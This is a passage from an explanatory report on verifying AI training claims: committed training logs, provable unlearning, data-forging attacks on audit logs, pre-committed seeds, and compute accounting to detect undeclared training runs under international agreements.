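Watermarks may not survive either. If the surrounding software adds the pattern, as in the design for text, a person who runs their own copy can leave out that step. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but further training may weaken it. Such training also raises the question of whether the copy is still the provider's model.

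A provider in this position can deny only that its own service produced the file. If the woman's image came from a copy of the model on someone's laptop, the provider's log could be complete and accurate even though its model made the image.

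## Can a developer prove that certain data was not used, or that a training run never took place?

Suppose a novelist asks an AI developer whether it trained a language model on her latest novel. The developer says it didn't, and adds that it has trained no unannounced models. A proof of absence can help check the claim about the novel if the developer also proves how it trained the model. To check the claim about unannounced models, an inspector needs to know how much computing the developer could have done.

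### A training run as a log

A model's weights usually start as random numbers, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. From time to time it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

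A developer can record all this in a committed log:

```
entry 0:  hash of starting weights W0 and training settings
entry 1:  hash of batch B1, hash of weights W1
entry 2:  hash of batch B2, hash of weights W2
...
```

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early version, in which the developer puts hashes of the training data and the order of its use into a hash tree and signs the root. The paper argued that the developer can't lie about the data, because the same inputs always produce the same weights.

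The developer could also put the hash of every training document in a sparse Merkle tree and show the novelist that her novel's leaf is empty. But the developer could commit to a dataset without the novel and train on a different one, so it must also prove that the model's weights came from the committed dataset and nothing else.

### Linking the dataset to the weights

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that provides this link. The protocol is meant for people who give a company their data and later want it deleted, including from any model trained on it. Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a trained model, and the most thorough method is to retrain without the record.

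The company keeps one list of hashes for training records and another for deleted records. With each new version of the model, it publishes hashes that commit it to the model and both lists. When a user asks for a deletion, the protocol has three steps:

1. The company moves the record's hash to the deleted list and updates the model by an agreed unlearning method.
2. It publishes a succinct proof that it ran the method correctly, that it removed nothing from the deleted list, and that no record is on both lists.
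3. It proves to the user that her record is on the deleted list.

Since no record can be on both lists, the user's record is absent from the training list. Every later update comes with a proof that the company added nothing from the deleted list, so it can't quietly put the record back. The novelist never gave the developer her novel, but the developer could adapt the protocol by putting the novel's hash on the deleted list before training.

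In tests, it took less than a second to prove that a record was on the deleted list. It took about four and a half minutes to prove the training of a simple linear model with 100 records, and 24 minutes for a neural network with four hidden neurons, which is far smaller than today's language models with their billions of weights.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it takes a long time, is often randomised, and carries its state from step to step. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. They consider proving every training step of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

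A 2025 system by Sun and colleagues is faster. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) puts its proving time at under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. If that time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 10 billion would need up to 1,000 seconds per step. Proving 100,000 steps one after another would then take up to about three years, although many machines could share the work.

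*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, that changes relatively few weights. Each training step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on the settings, so proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Such a proof doesn't cover how the existing model got its weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this loophole, in which a developer trains on private data first and on approved data afterwards. To show that a particular novel was never used, the proof has to go all the way back to the random starting weights.

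### Cheaper checks

In Liang and colleagues' design, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The proof does not cover training. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

The auditor could test how accurately the model predicts a passage from the novel. Unusually high accuracy would suggest that the developer had trained on the passage. Ordinary accuracy would be much weaker evidence that the developer hadn't, because a model can be trained on a text without memorising it.

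Liu and Sharma instead record every training step in a signed chain, with hashes of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. Their software repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change in the weights. For a model with two billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19%.

Repeating a random sample of steps is much more likely to catch a lie that affects many steps than one that affects a few. If the software repeats 1% of steps and the developer hid the novel in a single step, the chance of detection is at most 1%.

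Liu and Sharma's method can expose a false claim that a developer withheld a document from training only if the developer discloses its weights, training data and training procedure. Their practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines and signs the record. They assume that the developer can't imitate or alter this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machines and may have a reason to lie.

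### Different data, nearly the same weights

An auditor without a full proof might ask for the log of batches and checkpoints, rerun some of the training steps, and check that each batch leads to the next checkpoint. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could pass this check with a log that omits an example used in training.

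Their method, called forging, exploits the averaging of gradients. Take a model with one weight, now at 0.50, which each step changes by 0.1 times the average gradient:

```
real batch:    gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 (the novel)    average 3
forged batch:  gradients 1, 2, 4 and 5                average 3

new weight in both cases:  0.50 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.20
```

The developer trains on the real batch and writes the forged one in the log. In a real model, the forged batch would have to match the average for millions or billions of weights at once. But the match needn't be exact, because auditors usually allow a small difference. Even an honest developer's training step may not repeat exactly, since computers round numbers and the result depends slightly on the order of addition.

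Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To remove one image from the log, they drew random batches without it and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and recorded weights, measured across all the weights, was about 10⁻⁶ (a millionth). Larger batches made forging easier because their averages vary less.

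They concluded that neither a model's weights nor a plausible log can settle whether the developer trained on a particular example. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer could exploit this. If someone produced statistical evidence that the developer had trained a model on her data, the developer could respond with a forged log that omitted her data.

### How close a forgery can get

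Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors that forgeries leave with ordinary rounding differences in four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding differences at standard precision, so an auditor who had measured those differences would easily notice the error.

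Forgeries of a single example were harder to detect. When the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the model used bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, the error was sometimes no larger than the rounding differences. At other points in training it was much larger, and a forger has to replace the example every time it is used. Even so, this case is the closest to the novelist's, which also involves one document among many.

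Baluta and colleagues argue that auditors should accept no difference, and they proved that existing forging methods can't achieve an exact match. Suliman and colleagues confirmed that an honest step can repeat exactly on the same type of hardware if the software fixes the order of its calculations. But on a different type of graphics processor, the same settings gave a difference of about 10⁻⁶ for a digit-recognition network, similar to the error in the test by Thudi and colleagues. An auditor who allowed for different hardware might therefore accept some forgeries.

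Exact forging may be infeasible. Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many batches could in theory give the same gradient, but most would contain impossible data, such as pixels with values outside the permitted range. They conjecture that no computer could feasibly find a valid batch, even for a simple model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a randomly chosen example would almost never closely reproduce a given update. The proof doesn't cover deliberately engineered data, which a dishonest developer might use.

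### Fixing the data order before training

A forger must be able to choose batches after seeing the real training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent this by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number from which the software derives the random starting weights and the order of the data.

The timing matters because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, a log that nobody can change isn't enough. A developer could train in secret, forge a log, and present only the forged log. Even a full proof of training might not help, because the developer could run the forged batches and prove that it had done so. The proof would be valid and none of the batches would contain the novel, but the developer would have chosen them to reproduce what the model had learned from the novel.

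One way to prevent this is for the developer to commit to its dataset before an outsider supplies the seed. A secret rehearsal is then of little use for forging, because the new seed gives different starting weights and batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025), another design for proving unlearning, includes defences against two known ways of choosing forged batches, but others may exist.

An auditor still has to check that the developer followed the committed order. Choi and colleagues describe checks that can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in training. But they warn that any check using much less computation than the training itself is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

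One of their checks uses the fact that a model predicts a text especially well just after training on it. This can show that the developer used the data it declared. Liu and Sharma object that it doesn't rule out training on undeclared data as well, which is what worries the novelist.

### Copies, extracts and paraphrases

Even a perfect proof that a novel's hash is absent from the committed dataset may not show that the novel's text is absent. Developers often split long documents into pieces and remove formatting before training. If the dataset contains every chapter as a separate entry, the hash of the complete novel will still be absent.

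The protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues makes this problem worse because it attaches an identifier to each record to tell the company whose it is. If a second user uploaded the same novel, the copy would count as a different record. The protocol's guarantee excludes this case, since an honest user might happen to have the same data.

Better searches can find some copies. Liu and Sharma look for any fragment of the training data using a rolling hash, which a program can quickly recalculate as it moves through a text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and later answers auditors' queries with proofs. An auditor could use a query to look for any run of 50 words in the data that also appears in the novel.

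A translation, a detailed plot summary or a close paraphrase could pass that test. The developer could also train a private model on the novel, have it write similar stories, and add those to the committed dataset. The log would then be complete, the proof of training would be valid, and the novel would be in neither the dataset nor the batches.

Close substitutes for the training data also make a log easier to forge. Thudi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, replacing examples with sufficiently similar ones changes each update so little that the log still passes verification. A developer with a good paraphrase of the novel could therefore train on the novel and record the paraphrase in the log instead.

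### Runs that nobody declared

The developer also claimed that it had trained only the models it announced. It could publish a complete, proven log for each of them, but, as with Zhao's two histories, those logs would look the same if it had also trained another model in secret. To check the claim, an inspector needs a record that would look different if there had been a secret training run.

Training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of time. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has can therefore calculate the most computing it could have done in a given period, then subtract the computing used for verified work. The remainder is the most that an undeclared run could have used.

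Choi and colleagues built on a 2023 framework by Shavit for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. In Shavit's framework, AI chips occasionally save evidence of the weights they hold in memory, developers keep enough records to explain those weights, and authorities track chip sales so that nobody can build a hidden stock. Inspectors can then examine a random sample of chips. This will probably reveal an undeclared run that left evidence on many chips, but it could miss one that left evidence on only a few.

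*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors first exclude computers too small to support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then check that nobody is using the remaining computers for such a run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with added security hardware that can verify claims about the computations they perform. If such claims cover nearly all significant computation in a data centre, inspectors can conclude that no significant unverified computation took place there. Inspectors could also match every published model to a verified run, but this check would miss any model that the developer kept private.

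### A month's computing budget

Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips in the developer's data centre, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 days, that gives 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer attributes 7 million of them to declared training and customers' requests, and inspectors rerun samples of this work to check how long it takes.

The inspectors estimate that the developer could have overstated the declared work by up to 400,000 chip-hours without being caught. They also think it could have up to 500 chips elsewhere that they haven't found. An undeclared run could therefore have used:

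| Where the computing could come from | Chip-hours | Operations at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time with no declared use | 200,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Overstated work | 400,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips that inspectors missed | 360,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 960,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

If these estimates are right, no undeclared run of more than about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations took place in those 30 days, but the inspectors can't exclude a smaller one. If an agreement banned undeclared runs above 10²⁵ operations, the accounts would show that the developer hadn't completed one within the month. But the developer could save checkpoints and continue the run later. Over twelve such months, the same gaps would add up to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the limit.

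The estimate of missed chips is probably the hardest to check, because inspectors have to find data centres that nobody told them about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspected sites, asking suppliers what they have delivered, and looking for buildings in satellite and infrared images. It also suggests checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

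Measuring network traffic could lower the limit further. Chips that train one model together usually exchange large amounts of data, so spare hours scattered across many sites are less useful than the same number at one site. If inspectors found very little traffic between groups of chips, they could rule out many ways of combining those hours. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which weakens this argument and makes hidden sites harder to find.

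Accounting for computing can't settle the novelist's question, because training on one book takes so little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 10 billion weights once on a 150,000-token novel would therefore take about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, or nine seconds on one of the developer's chips at full speed.
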